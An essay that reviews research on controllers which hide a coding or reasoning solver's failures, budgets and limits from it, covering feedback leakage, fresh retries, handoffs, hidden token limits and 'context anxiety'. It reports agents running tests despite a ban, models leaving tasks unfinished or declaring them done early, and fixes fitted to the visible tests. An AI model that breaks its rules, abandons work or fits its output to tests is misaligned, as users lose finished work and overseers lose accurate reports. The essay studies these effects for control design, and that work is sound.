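Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write Java control software for three robots. Their system, Forge, translates the Java into formal models, and three tools then try to prove, for example, that the software can't get stuck. Forge turns every failed check into an instruction for the next version. None of 30 single attempts passed all the checks. With full feedback, all 15 runs passed within two or three versions. In another 15 runs, the solver saw compile errors and the results of other early checks, but nothing from the three tools. All 15 ended with software that failed at least one tool's checks.

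The runs without detailed feedback also stopped earlier, so this is weaker evidence for detail than it looks. The loop ended as soon as the software passed all the checks that the solver could see, which happened after one version in five runs and after two in the other ten. The solver never learned that anything was still wrong. With pass/fail feedback it would have known and kept trying, but Wei and colleagues did not test that. The number of versions is probably not the whole explanation, since 12 of the 15 full-feedback runs needed only two, although the restricted runs that wrote a second version used it to fix other errors.

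Some of the failures would have been hard to fix from a pass-or-fail verdict alone. In one robot's software, a final mode did nothing, which is harmless in Java. Two of the three tools accepted this, but the third required an explicit idle step. A solver told only that its software had failed might have rewritten many other parts before adding that step.

Resampling would also have helped little. For one robot, all ten single attempts used a name that clashed with the reserved word "clock" in the formal tools, and extra attempts don't help if they repeat the same mistake. A controller could prevent this failure without any feedback by listing the reserved words in the original prompt, which would inform the solver about its tools without revealing anything about its own record.

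The other study found that withholding results reduced the agents' performance very little. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, gave three coding agents 200 real bugs from public software projects. Each agent worked on every bug under several rules, from free use of tests to a ban on running the project's code. The agents never saw the official tests that decided whether a fix counted.

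| Agent and set of 100 bugs | Solved without running code | Solved with free use of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first set | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, second set | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, first set | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, second set | 73 | 75 |

The average difference for these two agents was 1.25 percentage points, which is well within what chance could produce. A third agent, with a small open model, solved about 10% of the bugs either way. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the ban, so the researchers repeated one set with the test commands blocked. It then solved 63 bugs instead of 67.

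The agents' behaviour explains much of this. In the bugs they solved, Claude Code and Codex found the right file more than 95% of the time, whether or not they could run anything. In more than half of all cases, they made a single edit and never changed it. Among the failures where the agents were free to run tests and ran some of their own choosing, those tests had passed at some point in 81% of Claude Code's cases and all of Codex's. The feedback was detailed, but it came from the wrong tests and indicated that the fixes worked.

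The study shows that these agents gained little from their own tests, but the frequent false reassurance suggests that they might gain a lot from a verifier with access to the official tests. A real loss of a few points is also possible, because a stricter statistical analysis could rule out a difference of more than five points in only one of the six comparisons. The models may also have seen some of these public fixes in training, although Lin and colleagues found that few of the fixes were identical under the two rules.

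The small open model did best when its instructions allowed only one test run, solving 14 and 17 bugs in the two sets compared with 6 and 14 under free use. This is not evidence that one test result is better than many, because the model still attempted more than ten runs per bug under that limit.

Another attempt would have helped more than running tests did. Claude Code solved 127 of the 200 bugs without running code and 131 with free use of tests, but the two sets of solved bugs were not identical. A controller that made both attempts and kept whichever passed the official tests would have solved 142. An attempt without tests used less than half the tokens of an attempt with them.

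### When detail is worth sending

Extra attempts can make up for less detailed feedback. As a rough example, suppose a solver succeeds on 20% of its attempts, and detailed feedback raises this to 40% for every attempt after the first. In eight attempts, it solves 98% of problems with detailed feedback and 83% with pass/fail feedback. With pass/fail feedback, it needs 17 attempts to reach 98%.

The difference in possible leakage is much larger. By the earlier count of histories, the 17 pass/fail attempts can convey at most about 4 bits, while eight attempts with one of 32 error messages after each failure can convey at most about 40. If the controller can allow twice as many attempts, it can get the same result while revealing much less.

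The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that all problems are equally hard, but neither is true in practice. GPT-4 gained little in Blocksworld from going from 15 to 25 blind tries, and Claude made the same naming mistake ten times out of ten. When a solver keeps failing for the same reason, even a short error report may help more than any number of further guesses.

Detailed feedback therefore helps most when it points to a small, separate fault that the solver can repair, such as a compile error or an impossible move in an otherwise sound plan. It helps less when an algorithm is too slow throughout and the feedback says only that it is slow. A stronger solver can make better use of specific feedback but needs it less often, because it can find more of its errors by reading its own work. Retrying with only pass or fail is attractive when an attempt costs a few cents and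 a test suite can check it in seconds, but much less so when each attempt takes an agent several hours.

A controller could start with blind attempts and send an error report only after several have failed, though none of these studies tried it. In Blocksworld, that approach would have solved 68 of the 100 problems without any feedback. For the other 32, the detail in an error report might justify the information it leaks to the solver.

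The controller could also turn an error report into a clearer task. In the hotel example, the useful part of the first report is that guests don't occupy a room on the night after they check out. The controller could add this to the original prompt and start again, without mentioning that any program had failed. It could also add that the list of bookings may be empty. This wouldn't work as well for a fault in the solver's own code, such as updating a record too early, because the task contains no such record and the solver's next program might not either.

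## What a solver loses when every retry starts afresh

Retrying in a fresh context with an unchanged prompt hides every earlier try from the solver, but it also keeps the solver from building on them. In the puzzle experiments of Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 did about as well with such retries as when it saw its past answers with a bare verdict. But each of those tries was a single written answer. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code before it fails, so it loses much more when its context is wiped.

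### Retrying failed bug fixes

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 75 real bugs from 12 Python projects. The agent, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, read the public bug report and the output of the failing tests. It could then respond up to eight times, each time running a shell command, running the tests or declaring the task done. The agent made six first attempts at each bug, and 181 of these attempts failed, across 52 of the bugs.

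After each failure, the researchers restored the original code and had the agent retry under five conditions, which differed only in what they added to the original prompt. The plain retry added nothing, making it a fresh-context retry. The transcript condition added a shortened record of the failed attempt, ending with its test results. The lesson condition added notes that the same model wrote from this record, giving suspected files, a likely cause and next steps. The digest condition added a list, compiled by ordinary software, of the failing tests, their error lines and the files the agent had changed. The last condition added both the lesson and the digest.

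| Added to the original prompt | Failures fixed | Fixes that failed other tests | Failures fixed without failing other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 3 of 54 | 28.2% |
| Transcript | 39.2% | 11 of 71 | 33.1% |
| Lesson | 37.2% | 3 of 67 | 35.6% |
| Digest | 35.4% | 9 of 64 | 30.4% |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 16 of 72 | 30.9% |

Every kind of record did better than a plain retry, by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but no difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The confidence intervals run from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 19, so a solver that starts afresh may miss a fair number of fixes or none. The results also changed a lot during the experiment. The transcript seemed to help by 18.6 points on the first 46 bugs, but it did 5.9 points worse than a plain retry on the other 29. Success depended far more on which failure the agent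 was retrying than on what it remembered. The agent fixed 17 of the 181 failures in all five conditions and 63 in none.

The lesson did no better than the transcript it summarised, although it required an extra call to the model.

Where the transcript seemed to help, it did so mostly by getting the agent to edit the code. In 31% of plain retries, the agent changed no Python file, usually because it declared the task done or ran out of responses. With the transcript, this fell to 14%. When the agent edited a file that the official fix also changes, it succeeded 44% of the time in plain retries and 46% with the transcript. Ye and colleagues found this pattern only after seeing the data, and they point out that eight responses is a tight limit. An agent allowed more responses might give up less often and so lose less by starting afresh.

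For the last two columns of the table, the researchers later ran the successful fixes against each project's full set of tests. Fixes by agents that had seen earlier test output, in the transcript or the digest, more often failed other tests that the official fix passes. An agent that knows how its last fix failed may aim the next one at those particular tests. This would be consistent with the earlier counting argument that detailed replies make it easier to fit a program to its tests. Many of the extra failures were minor, such as code that broke a project's formatting rules, and the pattern is weaker without them. If only fixes that fail no other tests count, the transcript's advantage shrinks from 9.4 points to 5.0, while the lesson's stays at 7.2.

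### The news of failure and the record of the work

Every record in this study began with a short notice that a previous attempt had not passed the tests and that the workspace was back in its original state. In a further experiment, some retries received only this notice. It contains the information a controller would most want to hide, so the result shows what a solver loses without it.

The researchers ran this experiment on the failures of gpt-5.4-mini and the larger gpt-5.4, which had failed only 85 of its 450 first attempts.

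| Added to the original prompt | Failures fixed by gpt-5.4-mini | Failures fixed by gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 48% |
| Notice only | 31% | 41% |
| Notice and lesson | 37% | 47% |
| Notice and transcript | 43% | 58% |

The notice alone had no significant effect on either model. With the transcript, gpt-5.4-mini fixed 12.2 points more of its failures than with the notice alone. Of the twelve planned comparisons, only this one remained significant after correction, and that run stopped after 156 of the 181 failures. The gap for gpt-5.4 was larger, at 16.5 points, but with so few failures it was too uncertain to be significant. An earlier replication with gpt-5.4 showed the same pattern. A plain retry fixed 43.5% of its failures, the transcript added 10.6 points and the lesson added 7.1, but neither gain was significant.

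The useful part of a failure's history may therefore be the record of what the files contain, what the agent changed and what happened next. Telling the agent that it failed seems to add little. If so, a controller can omit that message, which tells the solver most directly about itself, and lose almost nothing.

But the experiment doesn't quite establish this. The confidence interval for the notice's effect includes a gain of up to 12 points for the smaller model. More importantly, every retry that got the transcript also got the notice, and a transcript that ends in failing tests would show the failure even without the notice.

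### The case for forgetting

Engineers disagree about whether failures should stay in the context. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes the argument for keeping them, that a model will stop repeating a failed action if it can see the failure. The opposite view is that a failed attempt makes the next one worse, and Yang (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of this in *Why Retrying Fails*.

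An attempt in this model has T steps, all of which must succeed. Each step fails with probability ε₀ if the context is clean, and with a higher probability ε₁ if it contains a failed attempt. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T in a clean context and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T in a contaminated one. The chance of succeeding within K tries is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K − 1)

if failures stay in the context, and 1 − (1 − p₀)^K if the controller clears it before every try.

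Suppose a task has ten steps, and the error rate per step is 5% in a clean context and 10% in one that contains a failed attempt. An attempt then succeeds 60% of the time in the clean context and 35% in the other. Three fresh tries have about a 94% chance of solving the task, compared with 83% for three tries that share a context. A solver that keeps the same context needs six tries to do as well as it would with three fresh ones.

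Yang's proof that clearing the context always helps assumes that a failure can only raise the error rate. If the solver learned from its first failure and its error rate fell from 5% to 3%, the same formula would give 97% for the shared context, and clearing it would be the worse choice.

The paper fits the model to data, but the fit is weak evidence. A commercial coding agent called Verdent solved 76.1% of a set of real software problems on the first try and 81.2% within three consecutive tries. If its tries had been independent and all problems equally hard, it would have reached 98.6%. Yang uses the first figure for p₀ and then picks the value of p₁ that makes the formula produce the second. The fit is bound to be perfect because one number is adjusted to match one figure. Two other agents, which did start afresh each time, fell even further short of the rate expected from independent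 tries, by 37 and 35 points within five tries. Yang attributes their shortfall to some problems being harder than others, which could also account for all of Verdent's.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of contamination. They put wrong draft solutions into the contexts of 11 models and told the models to check each draft before solving the problem. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. On 21 problems from a 2025 student mathematics competition, a single wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B from 59% to 21% and GPT-5 from 91% to 85%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. Telling the models clearly that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. In the Game of 24, the models wrote expressions closer in structure to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they hadn't.

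Stronger models lost less, so this argument for forgetting may weaken as models improve. The drafts also contained only wrong reasoning, whereas the transcripts in the bug-fixing study included file contents and test results, which are true however badly the attempt went.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested which part of a failure's record makes a model repeat the failure. The study used six very small language models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, that called simulated office tools. When the transcript included a failed call and its error message, the models became more likely to write the same call again, and its probability among four candidate calls rose from 6% to 54%. Most of this increase came from the text of the call itself, since a transcript that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked produced 83% of the effect.

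Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Clearing the context led to the most repetition, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats as the ordinary transcript, and did not change the number of tasks solved. These models always wrote the most probable next word, so the same context led them to the same mistake. The tendency to copy was weaker in the larger models, and it may not be as strong in a model a thousand times their size.

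### When fresh attempts stop working

Even with randomness, fresh attempts eventually stop solving new problems. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu et al., 2026) showed this with a system that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. The system first makes up to 50 fresh attempts at a theorem. If all fail, it takes the attempt with the fewest errors and revises it up to 50 times, reading the previous version and Lean's error messages each time.

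On a test of 244 problems, the success rate from fresh attempts alone levelled off after about 80 tries. Fifty fresh attempts followed by revision solved more problems. Revision raised the success rate from 84.4% to 85.7% with one prover model and from 79.9% to 82.0% with another. These gains amount to three and five problems, but further fresh attempts rarely solved those problems.

Revision worked well only when it started from a good draft. When the system started from the best of one or ten fresh attempts, it still did much worse after 100 rounds of revision than it did with fresh attempts alone. This favours the mixed strategy suggested earlier, in which the solver sees its errors only once blind attempts have stopped yielding improvements.

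Continuing has almost no advantage over restarting in a quite different kind of solver. In *Resample the Answer*, Illouz (2026) studied a network with a few million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, one holding its current answer and the other its working. When an attempt failed, Illouz replaced the answer state with random values and either continued from where the network had stopped or restarted from the beginning.

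| Puzzles | Retries allowed | Failures recovered by continuing | Failures recovered by restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku | 16 | 89% | 88% |
| Hard Sudoku | 64 | 98% | 96% |
| Mixed pencil puzzles | 16 | 34% | 40% |
| Mixed pencil puzzles | 64 | 45% | 54% |

The differences after 16 retries were not significant. After 64, continuing did only slightly better than starting afresh on Sudoku and clearly worse on the mixed puzzles. Keeping the old answer reduced recovery. When the network continued with its answer state unchanged, it recovered only 74% of Sudoku failures and 16% of mixed-puzzle failures after 16 retries. Randomising the working state instead of the answer state hardly helped.

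This resembles the result for small language models, where the text of the failed call caused most of the harm. But a puzzle network loses little by starting afresh, since it has no file contents or error messages to carry over. It also used a built-in estimate of whether its answer was right to determine when to retry. A designer who wanted to limit what the solver learns about itself would have to move that estimate into a separate verifier.

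Restarting too early can lower a solver's success rate. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, gave two models a budget of 30 calls to fix bugs in a mathematics library, and compared one long attempt with restarting at call 16. The early restart raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.3 points, a gain that came from a single failed attempt. It lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 42 points, because that model often finished after call 16. A controller that stops its solver at a hidden limit therefore needs a limit based on how long that solver usually takes.

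### Passing on facts without the failure

A controller could try to keep the useful part of a failed attempt without telling the solver that the attempt failed. In a stripped handoff, the controller extracts facts about the task from the attempt, adds them to the original prompt and starts a fresh context. The new prompt contains no failed code, verdict or attempt number. Adding a sentence about departure nights to the hotel task, as suggested earlier, is a simple example.

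*Prover Agent* already does something similar. When revision fails too, other parts of the system propose smaller statements that might help and try to prove them. The prover then returns to the original theorem with the proved statements in its context. This solved two more of the 244 problems with each prover model, and raised the score on a harder set of 659 problems from 20 to 25. The extra attempts may account for some of the gain. A proved statement suits a handoff because it is true regardless of who proved it or what went wrong before.

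Choosing the facts is harder when the task is less formal. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on puzzle games in which a careless move can, without warning, make a level impossible to finish. The agents retried failed levels with their history cleared, kept in full or replaced by their own summary. None of the 126 retries completed the level. In the 24 summaries the researchers examined, the agent blamed missed clicks or missing observations and never recorded the real cause, which was that it had filled the last free holes on the board. A handoff based on those summaries would have passed on the wrong explanation for the failure.

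In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a card with the rules of each game, which raised the share of levels it completed from 50% to 60%. People who understood the games wrote the card, which described only the task. Similarly, a verifier that can identify why an answer is wrong may write a better handoff than the solver that failed.

The controller can also filter the failed work. Cheng and colleagues had models keep only the steps of a wrong draft that seemed correct and useful. On hard science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47% with no draft, 27% with a wrong one and 44% with a filtered one. Filtering removed most of the harm, but the model still did slightly better with no draft. In bug fixing, telling the solver where the bug is may not help much either. In 93% of cases, the lessons in the study by Ye and colleagues named a file that the official fix changes, but almost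 every retry that edited anything found such a file, with or without help.

No study has compared a stripped handoff with both a transcript and a plain retry. This comparison would be easy to add to the bug-fixing experiment, and the researchers could also ask the solver to estimate the probability that somebody has already tried the task.

The solver might well be able to tell from the controller's notes that its earlier attempts failed. If notes appear only on retries, a solver that knows this can count each note as a rejection. Leaving out the word "failed" makes the notes harder to read as information about the solver, but it doesn't lower the maximum leakage, because a controller that picks one of 32 notes after each failure can convey as many bits as a verifier that picks one of 32 error messages.

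The controller can make retries harder to recognize by adding notes to first attempts too. Suppose 40% of all calls are retries and every retry carries a note. If a quarter of first attempts also carry one, a solver that sees a note should put the chance that it is retrying at 73%. If every first attempt carries one, the chance stays at 40% and the solver learns nothing from the note's presence. The number of notes would also have to be the same on every try. A separate model could write the notes for first attempts by looking for unclear points in the task.

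A note's content can still reveal an earlier attempt. Any careful author could have written "The list of bookings may be empty", but "Sorting the whole list takes eleven seconds on the largest hotel" shows that somebody wrote a program that does this and timed it. The solver needn't conclude that it wrote the program itself, and without memory of other tasks it has little reason to, but it might guess if it knows how coding agents work.

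For programming tasks, the controller can most naturally disguise feedback as a worked example by turning a failing test into a sample input with its correct output. Programming problems often include such examples anyway. The solver then gets the most concrete part of the error report without any mention of an attempt. The risk is that the solver writes a program that works only on the examples. In the bug-fixing study, agents that had seen more test output wrote more fixes that failed other tests. The controller should therefore hold back enough tests to catch such programs.

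## What deployed agents do when they sense a limit

Even when a controller hides every failed attempt, the solver can still detect that its working space is limited. Companies that build coding agents know most about this, because their agents can run for hours and fill a context window. In September 2025, one of these companies noticed that a new model cut its work short when it predicted that it would run out of space.

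### A larger window than the model could use

Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported that planning performance rose by 18% and overall test scores by 12%, but that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design because the model managed its own work in new ways. For example, according to a longer Cognition post quoted in the LessWrong review *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Is a Very Good Model*, as the model neared the end of its context window, it began to summarise its progress unprompted and settled on fixes more quickly to close the task.

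That would be sensible if the window were nearly full, but Cognition also saw the model cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it had plenty of room left, as Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). The model's estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. The behaviour became known as "context anxiety", though the name needn't imply that the model felt anything.

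Sonnet 4.5 normally had a context window of 200,000 tokens, but some developers could switch on a test version with a million. Cognition switched on the larger window but still stopped the model at 200,000 tokens. The model then worked normally and no longer took the shortcuts.

Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, from October 2025, describes the mechanism that probably made this work. At the start of a conversation, Anthropic's servers sent the model the size of its window. After each tool call, they added a line with the token count, such as 35,000 used out of 200,000 and 165,000 remaining. With the larger window switched on, the stated size was a million tokens. When Cognition stopped the model at 200,000 tokens, the latest count would therefore have shown about 800,000 left.

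This is hidden truncation in practice, since the model didn't know where it would really have to stop. But Cognition hid the true limit by replacing it with a false one. The model still had a running count of its own tokens in its context and could tell that it would have to stop somewhere. The remedy is evidence that a solver can work well under a limit it doesn't know about, but not that it can stay unaware of having limits at all.

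The counter also makes the low estimates puzzling, because the model could have read the right figure in its context. A slightly outdated count doesn't explain them, since it would make the model think it had more room than it did. Perhaps the model relied on a rough impression of how long it had been working. It seems to have hurried when it wrongly thought it was nearly out of space, then taken its time when it wrongly thought it had 800,000 tokens to spare.

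Cognition did not publish success rates with and without the larger window, and its gains of 18% and 12% are for the rebuilt Devin as a whole, so the size of the window's benefit is unknown. But the fix changed what the model read about its usable space without changing the space itself, so the change in behaviour is fairly good evidence that the stated limit mattered.

The theory of safe interruptibility is of little use here because it concerns what an agent learns from interruptions in training. This model changed its behaviour within a single conversation, before anything had interrupted it.

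### Starting afresh with a handoff

Anthropic's engineers saw the same behaviour when they used Sonnet 4.5 to build complete applications without human help. They had two ways to deal with a full context window. In compaction, a summary replaces the earlier part of the conversation and the same agent continues. In a context reset, the controller clears the window and starts a new agent, which reads a written handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps.

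An engineer at Anthropic wrote in 2026 that context anxiety can persist after compaction because the agent doesn't get a clean slate. In Sonnet 4.5, the engineer wrote, the anxiety was strong enough to make context resets essential. The resets worked, but they made the controller more complicated, used extra tokens and time, and required a handoff containing everything the next agent needed.

The resets may also have helped by restoring coherence, which, according to the same account, models lose as the context window fills. Anthropic published no figures that separate this effect from that of removing the agent's sense that time was short, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the improvement.

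A handoff that lists finished work and next steps also shows the new agent that an earlier solver stopped partway. A controller could instead use a stripped handoff, which presents the remaining work as a new task. In the hotel example, it could supply a program that already reads the bookings and ask for a function that finds the overbooked nights. Programmers often start from existing code, so this prompt wouldn't suggest that an earlier solver had reached a limit.

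The behaviour had largely gone when the engineer switched to the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The engineer removed the resets and ran the whole build as one session, with the context compacted as it grew. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight" and uses them to show how quickly a workaround for a model's weakness can go out of date.

Both accounts present this as a difference between the models, but a missing token count may be a simpler explanation. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Context windows* listed Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as the only models that automatically receive a count of their remaining tokens. If Opus 4.5 never received the count, the engineer removed it by changing the model. A larger window doesn't explain the difference, since Opus 4.5 also has 200,000 tokens. The documentation describes the service a year later and may not match what Opus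 4.5 received at first, but the possibility that it had no count makes the case for a cure much weaker.

*Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a later Anthropic guide, reports that in very long sessions this much stronger model still occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to hand the work over, or trims what it was going to do. This happens most often when the controller shows it a countdown of remaining tokens, and Anthropic recommends not showing one where possible. The countdown is apparently not the only trigger, so removing it may not always be enough.

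If the controller has to show the countdown, Anthropic suggests telling the model that it has ample context left and shouldn't stop because of limits. An earlier Anthropic guide has a longer prompt telling Claude that its context window will shrink automatically as it fills, so it can keep working. These prompts are reasonable ways to get a product to finish its tasks, but they would be a poor choice for an ignorant solver because they explain the limit the designer wants to conceal.

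### Telling the agent its budget

Anthropic added the counter to help with long-running work. It compared a model without one to a contestant on a cooking show with no clock, and it trained Sonnet 4.5 to use the count to keep working until the end of a task. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, which presented this "context awareness" in September 2025, gave performance figures for other features but not for the counter. Automatically deleting old tool results improved performance on a search test by 29%, and adding a memory tool raised the improvement to 39%.

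Anthropic later made a different countdown optional. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that lets a developer choose how many tokens the model should use on a whole task and gives the model a running count of those remaining as it reasons, calls tools and reads the results. The countdown is meant to help the model do the most important work first and finish with a report instead of stopping in the middle of an action. The budget is only advisory, and a separate limit on each request cuts the model off. In late November 2026 the feature was available for most recent Claude models.

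One of these was Fable 5, for which Anthropic also advises against context-window countdowns. The two recommendations are compatible because a developer who sets a task budget wants the model to economise, while one whose agent still has plenty of context left doesn't.

The best controlled evidence for telling an agent its budget comes from web search. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents hard questions and two tools, one to search the web and one to open a page. Each agent could use each tool up to 100 times. In one condition, the agent received no information about this budget. In the other, a "Budget Tracker" reported after every tool call how many times the agent had used each tool and how many uses remained.

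Liu and colleagues tested two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4, all now old, on three sets of questions. The tracker raised accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Each figure averages only three runs, and some gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but it is unlikely that all nine comparisons would show a gain by chance.

They then varied the budget for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

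| Information about the budget | Uses allowed per tool | Correct answers | Average searches made | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| None | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| None | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

With a budget of 10, the agent that was told its budget did about as well as the uninformed agent did with 100, and it cost about a third less. The uninformed agent made only about 14 of its 100 possible searches, then stopped because it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. When the budget was large, not knowing it therefore hurt performance mainly because the agent gave up too soon, and only rarely because it reached the limit. With the tracker, accuracy at a budget of 100 rose to 14.6%, and it kept rising with larger budgets after the uninformed agent's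 accuracy had levelled off.

This experiment tested the numbers together with advice. The tracker's first message also included recommendations for using the tools at different budget levels, and each later message included an instruction to make the best use of the available resources. Some or all of the gain may have come from this advice. A controller can give such advice to an ignorant solver without mentioning any budget. For example, it could ask for an answer supported by at least three independent sources, which describes the task and reveals nothing about the solver.

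The controller could also refuse early answers. In a further test, when an agent proposed an answer, Liu and colleagues replied that it still had tool budget left and should look at more sources. This improved the uninformed agent's results up to a point, and the tracker improved them further. Asking for more sources without mentioning the budget might have had much the same effect, though the solver would still learn that something was reading its answers.

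The search experiment and the reports of context anxiety may describe the same tendency, although they seem to disagree about whether a model should know its limit. An agent keeps searching when it reads that it has 90 searches left, and wraps up when it reads or wrongly infers that it has few tokens left. If so, Cognition's false million-token limit worked partly by encouraging the model to continue. None of these studies compares a true count, an inflated count and no count under the same real limit, so they can't show whether a solver with no count would perform as well as one with a reassuring count.

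### Estimating how much a task will take

Even with an accurate token count, a solver needs to estimate how many tokens the rest of the task will take before it can plan. *Lost in Context*, a systematic study of context anxiety, found that frontier reasoning models sometimes gave up on problems they could solve, partly because they couldn't accurately judge how many tokens a solution would need. They also worked less efficiently when they perceived a constraint. The study found that models could learn other strategies for long problems.

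Better models aren't necessarily much better at estimating how much budget they still need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier agents in four environments. At each step, an agent had to give a lower and an upper bound on the budget it would still need, and raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish. The correlation between general ability and budget-awareness was about 0.35, so ability accounted for about an eighth of the variation. Training improved the estimates.

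Some researchers are therefore training agents to know more about their own consumption. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the agent, after every step, the number of tokens it has left and the number the last step used. Before the next step, the agent has to state how many tokens it will use and keep to that number. This may well produce agents that use fewer tokens, but such an agent is nearly the opposite of a solver that doesn't know it is a program.

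An agent that stops early hasn't necessarily sensed a limit. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents a token budget in which to try to turn their own abilities into cheap software that could do a task at scale. In 48 of 60 runs, the result was clearly worse than the underlying model doing the task directly. The researchers then repeated the runs that the budget had ended, this time without the cutoff. Some agents improved substantially, but 47 of the 60 results were still clearly worse.

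One of the weaker models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, often declared its task complete near the start. In one run it opened an input file, received a shortened version with a notice that the output had a size limit, and submitted 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Someone who saw only the incomplete file might have attributed the missing work to context anxiety. A designer who hides the limit and still sees unfinished work should check how much of the budget the solver used before concluding that it guessed the limit.

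### Setting a limit the solver can't see

A solver that doesn't know its limit can't prepare for it. If the controller stops it in the middle of a rewrite, the program may be worse than before, and the solver won't have written a closing report. This is the strongest practical argument for a countdown. A hidden limit has to be high enough to make such stops rare.

Anthropic's advice on task budgets can help in choosing a hidden limit, even though it serves the opposite purpose. Anthropic recommends running a representative set of tasks without a budget, recording how many tokens each one uses, and starting with a budget that covers 99% of them. A hidden limit at that level would stop about one attempt in a hundred, provided later tasks resemble the sample. In the hotel example, a developer who found that 99% of attempts finish within 35,000 tokens would have good reason to raise the limit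 from 20,000. The extra cost is small, since attempts that need fewer tokens still end on their own.

The solver need not learn that it was stopped. When a Claude model hits the hard limit on its output, Anthropic's service ends the response and gives the reason to the developer's program. The controller can record the reason, discard the attempt and start again in a fresh context, after restoring the workspace as any such retry requires. If the controller instead puts the unfinished answer back into the context and asks the solver to continue, the solver can see that its text broke off mid-sentence, which reveals the limit.

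Discarding a long attempt can waste hours of useful work. In Anthropic's early system for building applications, one agent divided the project into a list of features, and another built them one at a time. The engineers did this to keep the agent on track, but it could also reduce the amount of work lost. A controller could run each feature as a separate task in a fresh context and save the code whenever a feature passes its tests. A hidden stop would then lose the work on at most one feature, and few solvers would get near the end of their context window.

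With Opus 4.6, the Anthropic engineer stopped dividing the build into features because the model could probably manage the whole build without that help. Dividing the work takes effort and can make it harder for a solver to see how the parts fit together. If a controller kept dividing the work for a model that no longer needed it, it would accept these drawbacks only to keep the limit hidden.

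## Whether training rebuilds what the feedback leaves out

Verdicts that a controller keeps out of the solver's context can still affect the solver's weights through training. The solver can earn more reward by predicting what the verifier will accept. A solver that does this has its own checker, so it may recover some of the information the controller withheld.

### How a pass/fail reward can produce a checker

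Suppose each draft of a program has a 30% chance of being right, and the solver can write two drafts per attempt but submit only one. A solver that can't judge its drafts succeeds 30% of the time. A solver that judges its first draft correctly 80% of the time, and writes and submits a second only if the first seems wrong, succeeds about 43% of the time.

Training can make checks more common without rewarding them directly. If a solver makes 16 attempts at the same task, some will happen to include a check. Those attempts succeed more often, and GRPO reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. Pass/fail rewards are enough, because only the difference in average reward matters. Flipping a quarter of the verdicts would halve that difference, from about 13 percentage points to 6, but attempts with a check would still score higher on average.

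One verdict conveys at most one bit, but training collects millions of verdicts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 scored answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. Their accuracy verdicts could convey up to 5.3 million bits to the weights, compared with 4 bits to the context in a loop of 15 tries. In practice, many verdicts convey nothing. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a similar training system, points out that the training algorithm GRPO makes no change for a question if every answer to it gets the same reward. The verdicts that change the weights therefore come from questions that the solver gets right only some of the time, which are also the questions where a checker is most useful.

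Restricting feedback can make a checker more valuable. Suppose training rewards the solver whenever any of eight attempts passes the external verifier. The solver would earn the reward 94% of the time without a checker and 99% with the checker described above, a gain of about 5 percentage points. If training scores each attempt separately, the gain is 13 points. By this arithmetic, a developer could weaken the incentive to develop a checker by rewarding the result of the whole loop. But the solver would then learn the task more slowly, since nearly every loop would earn the same reward.

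Psychologists have long suspected that constant or immediate feedback keeps people who are learning a movement from developing their own sense of error. Winstein and Schmidt (1990), in *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning*, found that people who heard about their errors after only half of their practice attempts did better on a later test without feedback than people who heard after every attempt. Swinnen, Schmidt and colleagues (1990) found that people learned less when feedback came the instant a movement ended than when it came a few seconds later. But a 2022 meta-analysis by McKay and colleagues found no clear overall benefit from less frequent feedback, so this is weak support for the idea even in people.

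### Self-checking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

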